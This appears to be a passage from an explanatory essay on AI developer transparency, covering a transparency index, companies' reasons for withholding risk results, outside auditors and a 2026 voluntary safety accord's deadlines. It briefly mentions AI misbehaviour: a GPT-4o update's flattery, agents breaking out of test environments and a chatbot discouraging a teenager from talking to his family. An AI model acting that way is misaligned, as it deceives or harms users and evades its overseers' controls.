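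Companies' disclosures fit this charge fairly well. Of the 13 developers in the transparency index, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before releasing a model and published the results with it. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: good capability results help sell a model, whereas a published risk may help someone sue. They also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, which they attribute to large companies wanting to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gaining little from reaching the top.

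But a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. IBM advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, and it also discloses more than any other company in the index. Its customers take on some of the risk when they build on a model, so they have reason to ask for evidence. The charge is strongest against claims that outsiders can't check.

Companies do much more testing than they publish, but the public has to trust that the unpublished tests are the right ones. OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o did not cover flattery, and outsiders learned this only when OpenAI explained itself afterwards.

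Another reply is that disclosure can be dangerous or harm a developer's business. Google told the index's researchers that details of its training data could help people poison it with harmful material, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to keep quiet about their data. Some of these arguments are persuasive. IBM put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million, so it probably has less to lose from openness than a company that spends billions.

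These reasons don't justify everything companies use them to withhold. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information. Yet Anthropic and Google both disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, which is about as sensitive as any item on the list. Publishing a bias score or the name of the manager who handles complaints would reveal no trade secret. The risk of being sued is real, but it's a poor reason for the public to accept silence, since the people who might sue are often those the model has harmed.

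### What an outside auditor could add

An auditor can examine material that a company has good reason not to publish, and then publish only a conclusion. That would answer much of the objection about secrecy. With enough access, an auditor could:

- rerun the company's tests on the products people use, including image tools and phone apps
- check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would let a model repeat memorised answers (none of the 13 developers discloses this adequately)
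- find out who is in charge of each risk, and whether that person has enough staff and the power to delay a release
- compare users' complaints with the company's public account of them

Some developers already pay outsiders to look for risks, and five of the 13 named those outsiders. But a company that hires an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees, and an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The results are more trustworthy if the evaluator publishes the scope of the work, the standard applied and any access the company refused.

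Six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord had no dates until 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then.

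The auditors could bring some discipline to companies that now disclose little. xAI scored 14 on the transparency index, and Nvidia declined to take part. But the deadline for hiring the auditors is a month before the minimum standards are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards will also be internal, so a company could pass by following rules it wrote itself.

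The scope may also be narrow. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That covers an agent that breaks out of a test environment, a danger with few published benchmarks, but it doesn't obviously cover invented citations, biased pictures, leaked addresses or a chatbot that discourages a teenager from talking to his family. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so a company could meet every deadline without giving its customers anything new to check.
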